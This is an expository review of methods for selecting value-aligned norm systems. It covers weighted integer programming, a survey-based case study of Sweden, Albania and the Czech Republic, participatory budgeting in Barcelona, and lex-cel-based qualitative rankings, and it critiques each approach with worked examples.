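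The equality measure above has another problem. When Prf is the difference between the scores of two states, the intermediate scores along a path cancel out, so only the first and last states count. A norm that leaves one player destitute for nine rounds and makes the players equal in the tenth would score the same as one that keeps them equal throughout. Sierra and colleagues suggest that later versions could consider how much preferences fluctuate along a path, which would help distinguish these two norms.

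### What each method needs, and where it fails

Judging actions requires only two numbers per action and value, while judging consequences requires a model of how the society works. To score the civility norms by their consequences, someone would have to know how often kicked garbage ends up in another agent's path and how long a trip to the bin takes.

The consequence method seems to rely less on invented numbers, but it mostly replaces them with a formula for the value that someone has to choose. Osman points out that income inequality alone can be measured by the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many others. Her group is working with a hospital in Barcelona to learn such formulas from doctors' judgements. The doctors mark whether an action on a patient promotes, demotes or does not affect each of four values, including autonomy, and an algorithm searches for the formula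 that best fits their answers.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) assumes only that people can say which of two things is more aligned with a value, and learns a numerical function from these comparisons. *Social Practices* (2022) uses no numbers. It counts an action as promoting a value if every state the action can lead to is better by that value's ordering. This avoids false precision, but it gives no way to weigh a small gain in civility against a large loss of time.

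Judging actions handles side effects poorly because a person has to foresee them and include them in the score. Serramia and colleagues, for instance, give kicking garbage a low civility score partly because it might hurt someone. A model of consequences can reveal effects that nobody foresaw, but only in the features it tracks and the values it scores. For example, the progressive tax leaves players with 3 each whether they both cooperate or both defect, so it removes the benefit of mutual cooperation. The equality score doesn't reflect this loss, and someone who looked only at that score would recommend the tax.

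Neither method, as published, deals with people who break the rules. The duty to clean up all garbage gets 0.5 on civility even if everyone ignores it. For the consequence method, Sierra and colleagues assume that only actions that comply with the norms can change the world. They also treat all transitions as equally likely, so their players do not respond to the taxes. A modeller could add evasion and realistic behaviour, and Barez and Torr propose weighting paths by their probability, but this requires data on what people would do. Simulations of norm effects are one way to estimate that.

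The action method has trouble with norms that interact, because it scores each norm separately and adds the scores. Suppose a speed limit alone improves safety by 0.2, a rule requiring number plates alone doesn't improve it, and the two together improve it by 0.5 because the police can identify offenders. Adding the separate scores gives 0.2. The consequence method can score the two norms together and get 0.5, but 20 candidate norms have more than a million possible combinations to score.

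Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, use the Shapley value from game theory to divide a joint effect among norms. A norm's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the norms could be added. The speed limit contributes 0.2 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is 0.35, which leaves 0.15 for the number plates. These shares explain a set of norms after the fact but do not transfer to other sets, since without the speed limit the number plates would again contribute nothing.

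For some values, consequences also seem to be the wrong thing to measure. Many people think a lie is dishonest even if it leaves everyone better off, and a score for the resulting state would not reflect this unless the state included a record of the lie. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a definition that ranks whole sequences of states and actions by how well they fit a value, and represents the ranking with a reward for each action in each state. Such a reward can penalise both the lie itself and any harm that follows.

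### Asking a language model for the scores

Language models could take over the tedious work of scoring many actions under many values, but recent work mostly uses them to score texts or single actions instead of norms. *MoVa* (2025) reports that a simple prompting strategy classified the morals and values in texts better than models trained for the task. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), one model finds which of Schwartz's values are present in a text, and another marks each as endorsed (+1), discouraged (−1) or neutral (0). On 240 examples, the system's agreement with human annotators was about 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people agreed at 0.75 on the easier question of whether a value was present.

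Norm selection needs a rating scale that can produce negative promotion scores. The scale in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* runs from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns", so it would convert easily. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) has a model rate texts from 1 to 6, where 1 means "not like this concept at all", so an action that violates a value may get the same rating as one that is irrelevant to it. Its prompt usefully tells the model to rate the recommended behaviour and ignore any mention of a value's name. Otherwise a norm could score well just because its drafter put "security" in the title.

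*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) comes closer to judging actions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved or disapproved of actions in a three-player game, 50 times for each situation, and the score was the share of approvals. The models ran at the setting that makes answers least random, so the share mainly shows how stable the answer is. An 80% share could be converted to 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the result would not measure how good the action is, since a model could approve of both a trivial kindness and a heroic rescue 50 times out of 50.

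The choice of model can also change the scores a lot. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) had two models use Schwartz's ten values to label the morals that people drew from stories. GPT-4o found no value in 35.9% of the morals, while Gemini found none in only 4.8%. A town that used GPT-4o would conclude that many of its norms had nothing to do with values, even though Gemini would find values in nearly all of them.

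*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues) compares the judgements of 11 models on everyday rules of thumb with those of 100 people from different demographic groups. This kind of check is important because a model's scores may fit one group's interpretation of a value better than another's. A designer using the method of Serramia and colleagues could also ask the model about doing and skipping each action in separate prompts. If both scores were positive, or both negative, they would break the sign rule, and a person would need to look at that action.

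## Choosing a norm set by weighted optimisation

Once every norm has a promotion score for every value, Serramia and colleagues use a weighted sum to combine the scores with the society's ranking of values. They then look for the sound norm system with the highest total.

### From a ranking to weights

A ranking gives only the order of the values, so the method has to turn it into numbers. Serramia and colleagues group equally ranked values into classes. The lowest class gets a weight of 1, and each class above it gets one plus the sum of the weights of all lower classes. For a value v in class η:

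$$r(v)=r(\eta)=1+\sum_{\eta\succ\eta'} r(\eta')$$

Four values in strict order get weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If a society strictly ordered all ten of Schwartz's values, the first would get a weight of 512.

The weights double at each step so that every value counts for slightly more than all the lower ones together. A norm that fully promotes the first of four values and fully demotes the other three scores 8 − 7 = 1. The lower values can still outweigh the first if the norm promotes it only partially. A norm that promotes the first value by 0.5 and fully demotes the rest scores 4 − 7 = −3.

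Ties also weaken the top value. If one value ranks above two tied ones, the weights are 2, 1 and 1, so the tied pair can cancel out the value above them. *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) adds up the weights of individual values instead of classes, which gives 3, 1 and 1. Both versions are legitimate, since the only requirements are that equally ranked values get equal weights and higher ones get more. However, either version adds information that the ranking does not contain, and other weights that fit the same ranking can lead to different norms.

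*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) presents an earlier version that accepts value systems in which some values are incomparable. It uses a random number between 0 and 1 for each value where the later formula uses 1, and adds only the weights of the values immediately below. If a society could not say whether liberty or safety matters more, the random numbers determined which value weighed more, so two runs on the same data could recommend different norms. The later version avoids this by requiring all values to be comparable.

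### The score and the program

The value alignment score of a norm system Ω adds up, over all its norms and all the values, the promotion π(v, n) times the weight:

$$va(\Omega)=\sum_{n\in\Omega}\sum_{v\in V}\pi(v,n)\cdot r(v)$$

In the public civility game, civility ranks above timeliness, so their weights are 2 and 1. The promotion scores from the previous section then give these totals:

- must clean up garbage in the way: 2 · 0.4 + 1 · (−0.5) = 0.3;
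- must clean up all garbage in sight: 2 · 0.5 + 1 · (−1) = 0;
- may kick garbage aside: 2 · (−1) + 1 · 1 = −1.

Only systems with a single norm are sound in this game, so the optimisation selects just one norm, the duty to clean up garbage in one's way. The stricter duty promotes civility slightly more, but it takes too much time even for a society that values civility most.

With a long list of candidates nobody can check every combination by hand, so Serramia and colleagues write the choice as a binary integer program. Each norm nᵢ has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the society enacts the norm and 0 if it does not:

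$$\max \sum_{i} x_i\cdot va(\{n_i\}), \qquad x_i\in\{0,1\}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_i+x_j\le 1 \ \text{ for every pair } (n_i,n_j) \text{ that is exclusive or in which one norm generalises the other}$$

Each constraint allows at most one norm of its pair, because the variables of two selected norms would add up to 2. The 2018 version has the same constraint for substitutable norms. For the civility game, the program maximises 0.3 times the first duty's variable, plus 0 times the second duty's variable, minus the permission's variable, with one constraint for each of the three pairs.

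The constraints make the problem difficult. Suppose norm A scores 0.5 and excludes both B and C, which score 0.3 each and are compatible with each other. Someone who started with the best single norm would choose A and stop at 0.5, while a solver would find that B and C together score 0.6.

The optimisation leaves out any norm with a negative score unless something forces it in, because omitting a norm adds 0. If every candidate does more harm than good by the society's values, the best norm system is empty. This corrects the 2017 model, in which every extra norm added support. In the 2018 version of the airport example, free crossing fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety, and the other four norms do the reverse. With free movement ranked first, free crossing has a positive score and each of the other norms has an equally large negative score, so free crossing alone should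 win. Serramia and colleagues still report the old answer, free crossing plus a form for either locals or visitors, but those systems score zero by their own formula.

### How long the solver takes

Norm selection is NP-hard, so a method that works for five norms might not work for 5,000. To test how well theirs scales, Serramia and colleagues generated random problems with 500, 1,000 and 5,000 norms and solved them on a PC with CPLEX, a commercial solver. They varied the number of levels of general and specific norms, the number of mutually exclusive pairs, and the budget, which was 25%, 50% or 75% of the combined cost of all the most general norms. They generated 100 problems for each combination, for a total of 27,000 experiments. At this stage the objective included only coverage and cost, weighted equally.

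Difficulty depended mostly on the ratio of generalisation relations to exclusivity relations. When this ratio was high, the solver finished almost immediately, and as it approached zero, solving times rose steeply. Serramia and colleagues explain that selecting a general norm rules out all its special cases at once, which leaves the solver less to check. However, the experiments do not fully separate the effects of the two kinds of relation, because the generator created more exclusive pairs whenever it created fewer generalisations. The size of the budget made little difference.

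The hardest problems had no generalisation. They took an average of 1.6 seconds to solve with 500 norms, 7 seconds with 1,000 and 280 seconds with 5,000.

Serramia and colleagues then added values to these hardest problems, with about one value for every 33 norms. For 5,000 norms, the median time was 199 seconds without values and 227 seconds when they linked norms to values at random. It was 191 seconds when 20% of the norms supported the most preferred values and the rest supported the least preferred. Clear differences in value support let the solver discard weak norms, while similar scores leave it more to compare. Each norm in these tests either fully supported a value or was unrelated to it, so the tests do not cover norms that promote one value and harm another.

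The solver is fast enough for real use. By November 2017 the French website Parlement et Citoyens, where citizens help draft laws, had collected 1,411 proposed articles from 11 consultations. The solver could process that many in well under five minutes. However, 1,411 proposals form almost a million pairs, and the input must specify which of them conflict or overlap. Serramia and colleagues left finding these relations automatically to future work, and until that is possible, preparing the input will probably take far longer than the optimisation.

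### Three countries in the European Values Study

The adoption scores that Serramia and colleagues took from the 2017 European Values Study are part of a larger case study of Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic. The survey has asked Europeans about family, work, religion, politics and other topics every nine years since 1981. In each country, an imagined policymaker has four candidate norms. Two concern adoption by homosexual couples, with one permitting it and the other prohibiting it, and two do the same for divorce when it is justified. Norms that permit and prohibit the same action are incompatible.

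The two values are again religion and permissiveness. The weight of religion is the share of people who called religion important or very important in their lives, and the remaining share is the weight of permissiveness. These shares replace the weights of 2 and 1 that the ranking formula would give.

The judgements are the two groups' average answers. The judgement on adoption uses the question about homosexual couples as parents. For divorce, people rated how justifiable it is from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and an answer x becomes (x − 5.5)/4.5.

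| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of religion | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Weight of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Adoption, judged under religion | 0.44 | −0.64 | −0.09 |
| Adoption, judged under permissiveness | 0.61 | −0.58 | 0.12 |
| Divorce, judged under religion | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0.01 |
| Divorce, judged under permissiveness | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| Score for permitting adoption | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.07 |
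| Score for permitting divorce | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0.25 |
| Selected norms | Permit both | Prohibit both | Permit both |

For example, permitting adoption in Sweden scores 0.31 · 0.44 + 0.69 · 0.61 = 0.56, and prohibiting it scores −0.56.

Serramia and colleagues conclude that ranking values is not enough to choose norms. Swedes and Czechs both put permissiveness first, but religious Swedes approve of adoption by homosexual couples, while religious Czechs on average slightly disapprove. Religious Swedes also view both actions more favourably than Albanians who do not consider religion important. This is good evidence that people interpret the same value differently in practice.

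The case is a weaker test of the weights. Both groups approve of both actions in Sweden and disapprove of both in Albania, so any positive weights would give the same norms there. The weights could change the result only for adoption in the Czech Republic, where the weight on religion would have to be above about 0.57 instead of 0.22.

The values also have little effect on the result. Each weight is a group's share of the respondents, and each judgement is that group's average answer, so the weighted sum is the average answer of the whole sample (apart from people who skipped a question). An official could get Sweden's 0.56 by averaging everyone's answer about homosexual parents, without asking about religion. Since the norms on adoption do not interact with those on divorce, the program only has to check whether each average is above or below zero.

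Another problem with the Albanian result is that the selected norm prohibits divorce even when it is justified, although the typical respondent seems to think that divorce is justified in some cases. Albania's score of −0.29 on divorce corresponds to an average answer of about 4.2 on the ten-point scale, where only 1 means that divorce is never justified. The conversion formula causes the mismatch by treating every answer below 5.5 as disapproval. A compromise, such as permitting divorce only on certain grounds, might fit Albanian opinion better, but it was not a candidate.

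### The objection from rights

A right to divorce is supposed to protect a person who wants to leave a marriage from other people's disapproval of divorce, but the weighted sum counts that disapproval. An Albanian woman who needs a divorce has no more influence on the score than a respondent whom the law will never affect, and if enough people disapprove strongly enough, she loses that right. Abia and colleagues similarly warn that when a utilitarian method combines many value systems, the majority can dominate and the result may ignore minority positions.

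Adoption is a less clear case because the child's interests matter too, and someone could deny that anybody has a right to adopt. But averaging opinions also leaves out the more modest claim that an agency should not reject a couple because other people dislike homosexuality.

Adding liberty as another value would not be enough to protect a freedom that the majority disapproves of. If liberty's weight comes from a survey, the same majority also decides how much that freedom counts.

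A better reply is to keep rights out of the sum and make them hard constraints. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues already have a constraint that would do this, although they designed it for regulations in force. For every norm n that must stay, they add

$$x_n=1$$

In the airport example, an existing duty to go through passport control excludes free crossing, so the solver cannot select it however well it scores. A constitutional right could constrain the solver in the same way. If Albania had to permit adoption by homosexual couples, the best remaining choice would be to permit adoption and prohibit divorce. Protecting the right would lower the total from 0.91 to 0.62 · (−1) + 0.29 = −0.33.

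Another option is to remove norms that violate rights from the list of candidates, but this can give a different result. If the prohibition of adoption were removed, the solver would still leave out the permission, because it scores −0.62, and Albania would have no norm on adoption. If there is no norm on kicking garbage, agents may presumably do it. But adoption needs approval from a court or an agency, so couples might still be unable to adopt.

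Hard constraints answer the objection mathematically, but somebody has to decide which rights to protect with them, and neither the survey nor the solver determines this. A legislature could just as easily use them to protect an unjust norm. The constraints must also prevent the solver from replacing a protected norm. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues describe a second option in which the solver may replace existing norms with better ones, and in their example it replaces passport control with free crossing, which costs nothing.

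Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is "inherently utilitarian". They mention the common criticisms that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value, and that promoting values may not be all that matters when choosing norms. They also list as limits their assumptions that the value system is known and the candidate norms are given. Where norms emerge without a legislator, the method can only measure how well those norms fit the society's values.

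### Adding costs: participatory budgets

The program can include the budget b of the 2017 model as one more constraint:

$$\sum_i x_i\cdot cost(n_i)\le b$$

The method with this constraint also suits participatory budgeting, where residents' projects replace norms. Two projects can exclude each other, such as pedestrianising a street and improving its traffic lanes, or one can include the other, such as pedestrianising a city centre and pedestrianising a street within it.

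Cities usually fund the project with the most votes first and then go down the list, skipping any that no longer fit the budget. One expensive project can therefore use up money that could have funded many cheaper ones. *Optimising participatory budget allocation* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2019) applied optimisation to votes on Decidim, Barcelona's online platform for citizen participation. In two local pilots, optimisation funded more projects, with more total support, than the usual procedure.

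The 2023 study by Serramia and colleagues added values, using data from Barcelona and Warsaw. They inferred the city government's values from its spending. Of the €2,066 million that Barcelona planned to spend in areas related to values, €403 million was for social welfare, which therefore got a weight of 0.195. Ecology got 0.119 and sport 0.014. A project scores 1 for a value if the city filed it under the matching area and 0 otherwise. For example, renewing a green space with a children's area counts towards both ecology and equality, so its alignment is 0.119 + 0.190 = 0.309.

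Serramia and colleagues treat votes and alignment as separate goals and compute the Pareto front, the set of affordable selections that cannot be improved on one goal without losing on the other. They avoid combining the goals in a weighted sum because good weights are hard to choose and the sum can miss some of the best compromises. They then treat the choice as a bargain between citizens and government and apply two rules from bargaining theory. The Nash rule picks the selection with the highest product of total votes and total alignment. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the one whose votes and alignment are closest to being the same fraction of their respective maximums.

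The results for Barcelona's Sants district, which had €3.6 million to spend, show what each step changes.

| Selection in Sants | Share of maximum votes | Share of maximum alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What the city funded | 60.4% | 24% |
| Most total votes | 100% | 86.6% |
| Nash rule | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | 90.1% | 95.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing the usual procedure, before values play any part. The city funded five projects, while the selection with the most total votes contains eleven. That selection is not better for everyone, because it drops the second most popular project, the reform of a sports facility, which cost €1.6 million.

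The Nash rule then makes only one change. It replaces a traffic-calmed "superblock" that had 2,004 votes with a pedestrianised street that had 1,626, because the city filed the street under social welfare and the superblock under ecology. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule goes further and drops the park improvement, which had the most votes of any project. Residents might find that hard to accept as a balanced compromise.

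On average, the Nash rule kept 98.3% of the maximum votes and 96.6% of the maximum alignment across Barcelona's ten districts. In Warsaw's 18 districts and its city-wide budget, the averages were 97.3% and 96.5%. Serramia and colleagues conclude that a city can take its government's values into account without overriding its residents, at least when the two roughly agree.

The figures are encouraging, but the scoring makes it easier to satisfy both votes and values. No project can have a negative score, so funding a project never lowers alignment, and a selection of many popular projects tends to do well on both goals. Serramia and colleagues note that pedestrianising a city centre harms mobility, but they don't include this harm in their data. If the scores included demotions, votes and values could conflict more sharply.

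Spending is also a doubtful measure of what a government values. Healthcare got a weight of 0.012 in Barcelona, slightly less than sport, probably because other levels of government pay for most healthcare. A council can also care a great deal about a policy that costs little, and it may spend a lot on another because the law requires it.

This study does not establish that a value system for the whole society can largely satisfy both voters and non-voters, although Abia and colleagues cite it as showing this. Its weights came from the city's spending, and it had no data on what non-voters wanted. Serramia and colleagues argue that an elected government represents non-voters too. That may justify giving the government's values some influence, but it isn't evidence that non-voters are satisfied.

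Abia and colleagues also point out that some projects, such as replacing stairs with ramps, matter greatly to a few people and not at all to others. Such a project may not get enough votes even if everyone who needs a ramp votes for it. In the Barcelona model, value weights would help it only if it fell under an area on which the city already spends a lot.

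## Choosing a norm set from a value ranking alone

The weighted score requires degrees of promotion and a formula that turns the value ranking into weights. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, propose a method that needs neither. The decision-maker only ranks the values and records which values each norm promotes. They argue that degrees of promotion are hard to determine, and that people easily introduce errors and biases when they turn qualitative judgements into numbers.

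### How several minor norms can outweigh a major one

More specifically, they argue that the weights can reverse the priorities they are supposed to express. Their example is a larger version of the airport border case, with seven candidates.

| Norm | Content | Promotes |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | All travellers may cross the border | Free movement |
| n2 | All must show an identity card | Safety |
| n3 | All must show a passport | Safety |
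| n4 | All must pass a security check | Safety |
| n5 | All must fill in a customs form | Safety |
| n6 | Foreigners must fill in a customs form | Safety |
| n7 | Locals must fill in a customs form | Safety |

Free crossing (n1) excludes every other norm, n2 and n3 are substitutable, and n5 generalises n6 and n7.

Suppose the society ranks free movement above safety, and the weighted method gives the two values weights of 2 and 1. Free crossing then scores 2, while {n3, n4, n5}, the norms on passports, security checks and customs forms, scores 3 because all three promote safety. The method therefore chooses these three norms, even though the society ranks free movement first.

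This happens because a value's weight depends on how many values rank below it, not on how many norms promote those values. A weight of 2 is enough to outweigh one norm for safety but not three, and 101 norms would outweigh a weight of 100.

However, the example leaves out the harm border checks do to free movement. When border checks count as demoting free movement, as in the 2018 version of the airport example, the weighted method selects free crossing. So the criticism holds for norms that promote a lesser value without doing much harm to a greater one, but border checks are a poor example.

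### From a ranking of values to a ranking of norms

A smaller example illustrates the three steps of the alternative method. Norm n1 promotes value v1, and norms n2 and n3 promote value v2. The society prefers v1 to v2, and n1 and n2 exclude each other.

The method first groups the norms that support each value and ranks the groups in the order of the values. Here {n1} ranks above {n2, n3}.

It then has to turn this ranking of groups into a ranking of single norms. For this Serramia and colleagues use lex-cel, short for lexicographic excellence, which Giulia Bernardi, Roberto Lucchetti and Stefano Moretti published in 2019. Lex-cel comes from social ranking theory, which ranks individuals by the performance of the groups they belong to. Suppose a ranking sorts groups into classes Σ₁ ≻ Σ₂ ≻ … ≻ Σₘ, with the best groups in Σ₁. The profile vector of an individual x counts how many groups in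 each class contain x:

$$\mu(x)=(c_1,\dots,c_m),\qquad c_i=|\{S\in\Sigma_i : x\in S\}|$$

Lex-cel compares two individuals' profile vectors lexicographically. At the first position where the vectors differ, the individual with the larger number ranks higher.

*Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals* (Suzuki, 2026) gives an example with four researchers. The joint work of 1 and 3 ranks first, the joint work of 2 and 3 ties for second with that of 1 and 2, and the solo work of 3 ties for last with the joint work of 1 and 4. The profile vectors are (1, 1, 1) for researchers 1 and 3, (0, 2, 0) for researcher 2, and (0, 0, 1) for researcher 4, so researchers 1 and 3 tie for first, followed by 2 and then 4.

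Most sets of norms have no place in the ranking because, like {n1, n2}, they are not the group behind any value. Serramia and colleagues put all such sets into one extra class at the bottom. The profile vectors are then (1, 0, 3) for n1 and (0, 1, 3) for both n2 and n3, so n1 ranks first and the other two tie. The last number never decides a comparison. Every norm belongs to exactly half of all possible sets, so two norms that tie in all the earlier classes also tie in the last one.

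Four axioms single out lex-cel:

- **Neutrality:** names do not matter, so swapping x and y in the ranking of groups swaps them in the result.
- **Coalitional anonymity:** the comparison of x and y depends only on the positions of the groups that contain one of them but not the other, and it does not matter who else is in those groups.
- **Monotonicity:** if x and y tie, and a group with x but not y moves up, x must come out strictly ahead.
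- **Independence of the worst set:** once x is strictly ahead of y, reordering the groups in the lowest class cannot change this.

Bernardi and colleagues proved that lex-cel is the only method that satisfies all four axioms. The last axiom also justifies putting the leftover sets in a class at the bottom. But the uniqueness result is only as persuasive as the axioms, and the last one already favours high positions over low ones.

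Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues (2021) simplify this part of the method in *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment*. They skip the groups and count directly how many values of each rank a norm promotes. This also avoids a problem with the 2020 procedure, which has to put one group in two places at once if exactly the same norms promote the first and the third value.

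The 2021 version also drops the questionable condition that mutually exclusive norms must not promote the same value. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right exclude each other, but either rule promotes safety.

Lex-cel ignores the size of a group. If two values rank equally, and one norm promotes the first while forty promote the second, all 41 norms tie, even though omitting the single norm would leave its value with no support. *Lexicographic Social Ranking on Monotonic Coalitional Rankings* (2026) describes a variant, L⁽¹⁾, that gives priority to an individual's contribution to smaller groups, which would rank the single norm first. For norm selection, this may give the single norm too much weight, because in the next step a norm outweighs any number of lower-ranked norms.

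### From a ranking of norms to a ranking of norm systems

The last step extends the norm ranking to all possible norm systems. Existing rules for ranking sets did not suit this purpose. Some of them look only at the best and worst members of a set, and all of them assume a ranking of the members without ties. Serramia and colleagues therefore devised a rule they call anti-lex-cel, which resembles lex-cel in reverse. If the norms fall into classes Ξ₁ ≻ … ≻ Ξᵣ, the rule counts how many norms of each class a norm system Ω contains:

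$$\eta(\Omega)=(|\Omega\cap\Xi_1|,\dots,|\Omega\cap\Xi_r|)$$

It then compares these vectors lexicographically. In the small example, n1 forms the first class and n2 and n3 the second.

| Norm system | Vector | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| {n1, n2, n3} | (1, 2) | No |
| {n1, n2} | (1, 1) | No |
| {n1, n3} | (1, 1) | Yes |
| {n1} | (1, 0) | Yes |
| {n2, n3} | (0, 2) | Yes |
| {n2}, {n3} | (0, 1) | Yes |

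The answer is {n1, n3}, the highest-ranked sound norm system. It ranks above {n2, n3} because it contains n1, and above {n1} because it also contains n3.

In 2021 Serramia and colleagues proved that anti-lex-cel is the only rule that satisfies four axioms of its own:

- **Simple dominance:** if norm x ranks above norm y, then {x} ranks above {y}.
- **Neutrality:** names do not matter.
- **Size monotonicity:** if S is at least as good as T, then adding norms to S makes it strictly better than T.
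- **Independence of the worst elements:** if S is strictly better than T, it stays better after T gains norms that all rank below everything in S.

The proof uses neutrality to show that two systems with the same vector must tie. Simple dominance and the independence axiom imply that one norm outranks any number of lower-ranked norms. The proof then uses size monotonicity to extend these results to any pair of systems with different vectors.

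Some of the axioms assume more than others. Size monotonicity assumes that every candidate norm does some good, so that more norms are always better. Independence of the worst elements produces strict priority, meaning that no number of lesser norms can make up for one better norm. The other three axioms don't require this priority, because a rule that compares sets by size, and uses the ranking only for sets with a single member, satisfies all three without it.

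This method gives priority to the highest-ranked norm, even when another affordable set has more norms that promote the most important value. Suppose norm A promotes both v1 and the less important v2, while norms B, C and D promote only v1, and there is enough money either for A or for the other three. A ranks above B, C and D because it also promotes v2, so the method selects {A}. The society puts v1 first, but it gets one norm that promotes v1 when it could have had three. The weighted method would score {A} at 3 and {B, C, D} at 6.

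This objection is nearly the opposite of the one against the weights. Serramia and colleagues openly follow the principle of preferring a few excellent elements to a larger set of mediocre ones. That principle makes sense for awarding prizes, but a society usually cares about how well its norms work together, not how good the best one is.

### The airport border under different rankings

When free movement is ranked first, n1 forms the top class of norms and the other six form the second. The system {n1, n2, n4}, with vector (1, 2), ranks above {n1}, with (1, 0), but it is unsound because free crossing excludes both checks. The best sound system is {n1}. The system {n3, n4, n5}, which won under the weighted method, ranks below it with (0, 3).

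With safety first, the six border checks form the top class. Serramia and colleagues name two winners, {n2, n4, n5} and {n3, n4, n5}, which differ only in the travel document, but their constraints allow four more. A sound system can contain one of the two document norms, the security check and one of the three customs norms, so six systems tie at (3, 0). Some of these require customs forms only from foreigners, and others only from locals. Requiring a form from everyone promotes safety more, but the method records only whether each norm promotes safety.

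If the two values rank equally, all seven norms tie and only the number of norms in a system matters. The same six systems win as when safety ranks first, because six candidates promote safety and only one promotes free movement. Serramia and colleagues criticise the weighted method for favouring values that many norms promote, but their method has the same bias when values tie. The weighted method would choose the same systems in both cases, so the two methods differ only when free movement ranks first.

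The bias disappears if the same number of norms promote each value. In a version of the example from 2021, a permission to cross freely and a ban on scanning baggage promote free movement, while a duty to show a passport and a duty to scan baggage promote safety. Each norm in one pair conflicts with one norm in the other. The method selects the first pair if free movement ranks higher and the second pair if safety does. If the values tie, four norm systems share first place, and two of them mix permissive and restrictive norms.

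### How integer coefficients reproduce the ranking

Seven norms already have 128 possible combinations, and the number doubles with every further norm. To avoid ranking them all, Serramia and colleagues give each norm an integer coefficient and again solve a binary integer program. A norm in class Ξᵢ gets

$$w_i = 1+\sum_{j>i}|\Xi_j|\,w_j$$

and the program maximises the sum of the coefficients of the selected norms. The constraints are the usual ones for soundness.

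The formula resembles the one for weights in the previous section, but it counts the norms in the lower classes instead of the values. Each coefficient is therefore one more than the total of all the norms below it. In the airport example with free movement first, the six safety norms get 1 each and free crossing gets 7, so the program maximises

$$7x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+x_6+x_7$$

Serramia and colleagues show that the same program solves a more general problem, which they call dominant set selection. The inputs are a list of elements, a ranking of their features, a record of which features each element has, and a test of which sets are feasible. The goal is to find a feasible set that no other feasible set dominates. Comparing two sets means ordering the elements of each from best to worst and finding the first place where they differ. The set with the better element there dominates. If one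 set runs out before they differ, the longer set dominates.

Their example is a school that has to give exactly three scholarships to eight students. Academic excellence ranks first, good behaviour and helping the staff tie for second, and punctuality comes last.

| Students | Excellence | Behaviour and helping | Punctuality | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 72 |
| s1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 36 |
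| s4, s7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 each |
| s3, s5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 each |
| s8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| s6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Students s1 to s4 belong to one group and s5 to s8 to another, and each group must get at least one scholarship. The solver selects s1, s2 and s7. Student s4 has the same coefficient as s7, but choosing s4 instead would leave the second group without a scholarship.

The coefficients only have to put sets in the right order, so they do not imply that s2 is twice as deserving as s1. To see that they give the right order, suppose norm system Ω ranks above Ω′, and let Ξₖ be the highest class in which the two contain different numbers of norms. The classes above Ξₖ contribute the same to both totals, and Ω has at least one more norm in Ξₖ, which puts it ahead by at least wₖ. The lower classes can reduce this lead by at most wₖ − 1, even if Ω′ contains all of their norms and Ω contains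 none, so Ω has the higher total. Conversely, a system with a higher total must also rank higher, since a lower rank or a tie would have given it a lower or equal total. The highest-ranked sound system is therefore also the solution of the program, and systems tie in the ranking exactly when their totals are equal.

The size of the coefficients could be a problem in practice. If the 1,411 proposals from Parlement et Citoyens were spread evenly over ten strictly ranked values, with each proposal promoting one value, the top coefficient would be about 142⁹, or 2 × 10¹⁹. Double-precision arithmetic represents every whole number exactly only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵. A program can avoid such large numbers by first finding the largest possible number of norms from the top class, then fixing that number as a constraint and moving on to the next class. Neither the 2020 nor the 2021 paper reports solving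 times.

### What a yes-or-no record leaves out

The method needs less information than the weighted one, but it ignores how strongly a norm promotes a value. A norm that barely promotes the top value counts as much as one that promotes it greatly, and either outranks every norm that promotes only lesser values. Much therefore depends on whether a norm is judged to promote the top value at all, which gives anyone who wants a norm enacted a strong incentive to claim that it does.

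The record also omits any harm a candidate does to a value. Serramia and colleagues assume that every candidate is beneficial, so under size monotonicity the method enacts each one that is compatible with the rest. It would therefore enact a candidate that slightly promotes the least important value and badly damages the most important one, provided that candidate conflicted with nothing better.

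The ranking of values must be complete, as in the weighted method. A decision-maker who cannot compare free movement with safety might rank them equally to stay neutral. At the airport, the tie would give the same result as ranking safety first.

Another limit that Serramia and colleagues mention is that only single elements can have features. Gender balance, for example, belongs to a group rather than its members, so it cannot appear in the ranking. A decision-maker could still impose a quota as a constraint, as the school did with its two groups.

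### Multi-criteria lex-cel: adding degrees and harm

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making*, show that the yes-or-no record can fail badly. In their example, a hospital has to decide whom to admit, and the right to life ranks above austerity. The table gives their verbal grades, followed in brackets by the numbers they use for the weighted method.

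| Norm | Right to life | Austerity |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everybody | High promotion (1) | High demotion (−1) |
| Refuse everybody | High demotion (−1) | High promotion (1) |
| Admit the young | Promotion (0.7) | Demotion (−0.2) |
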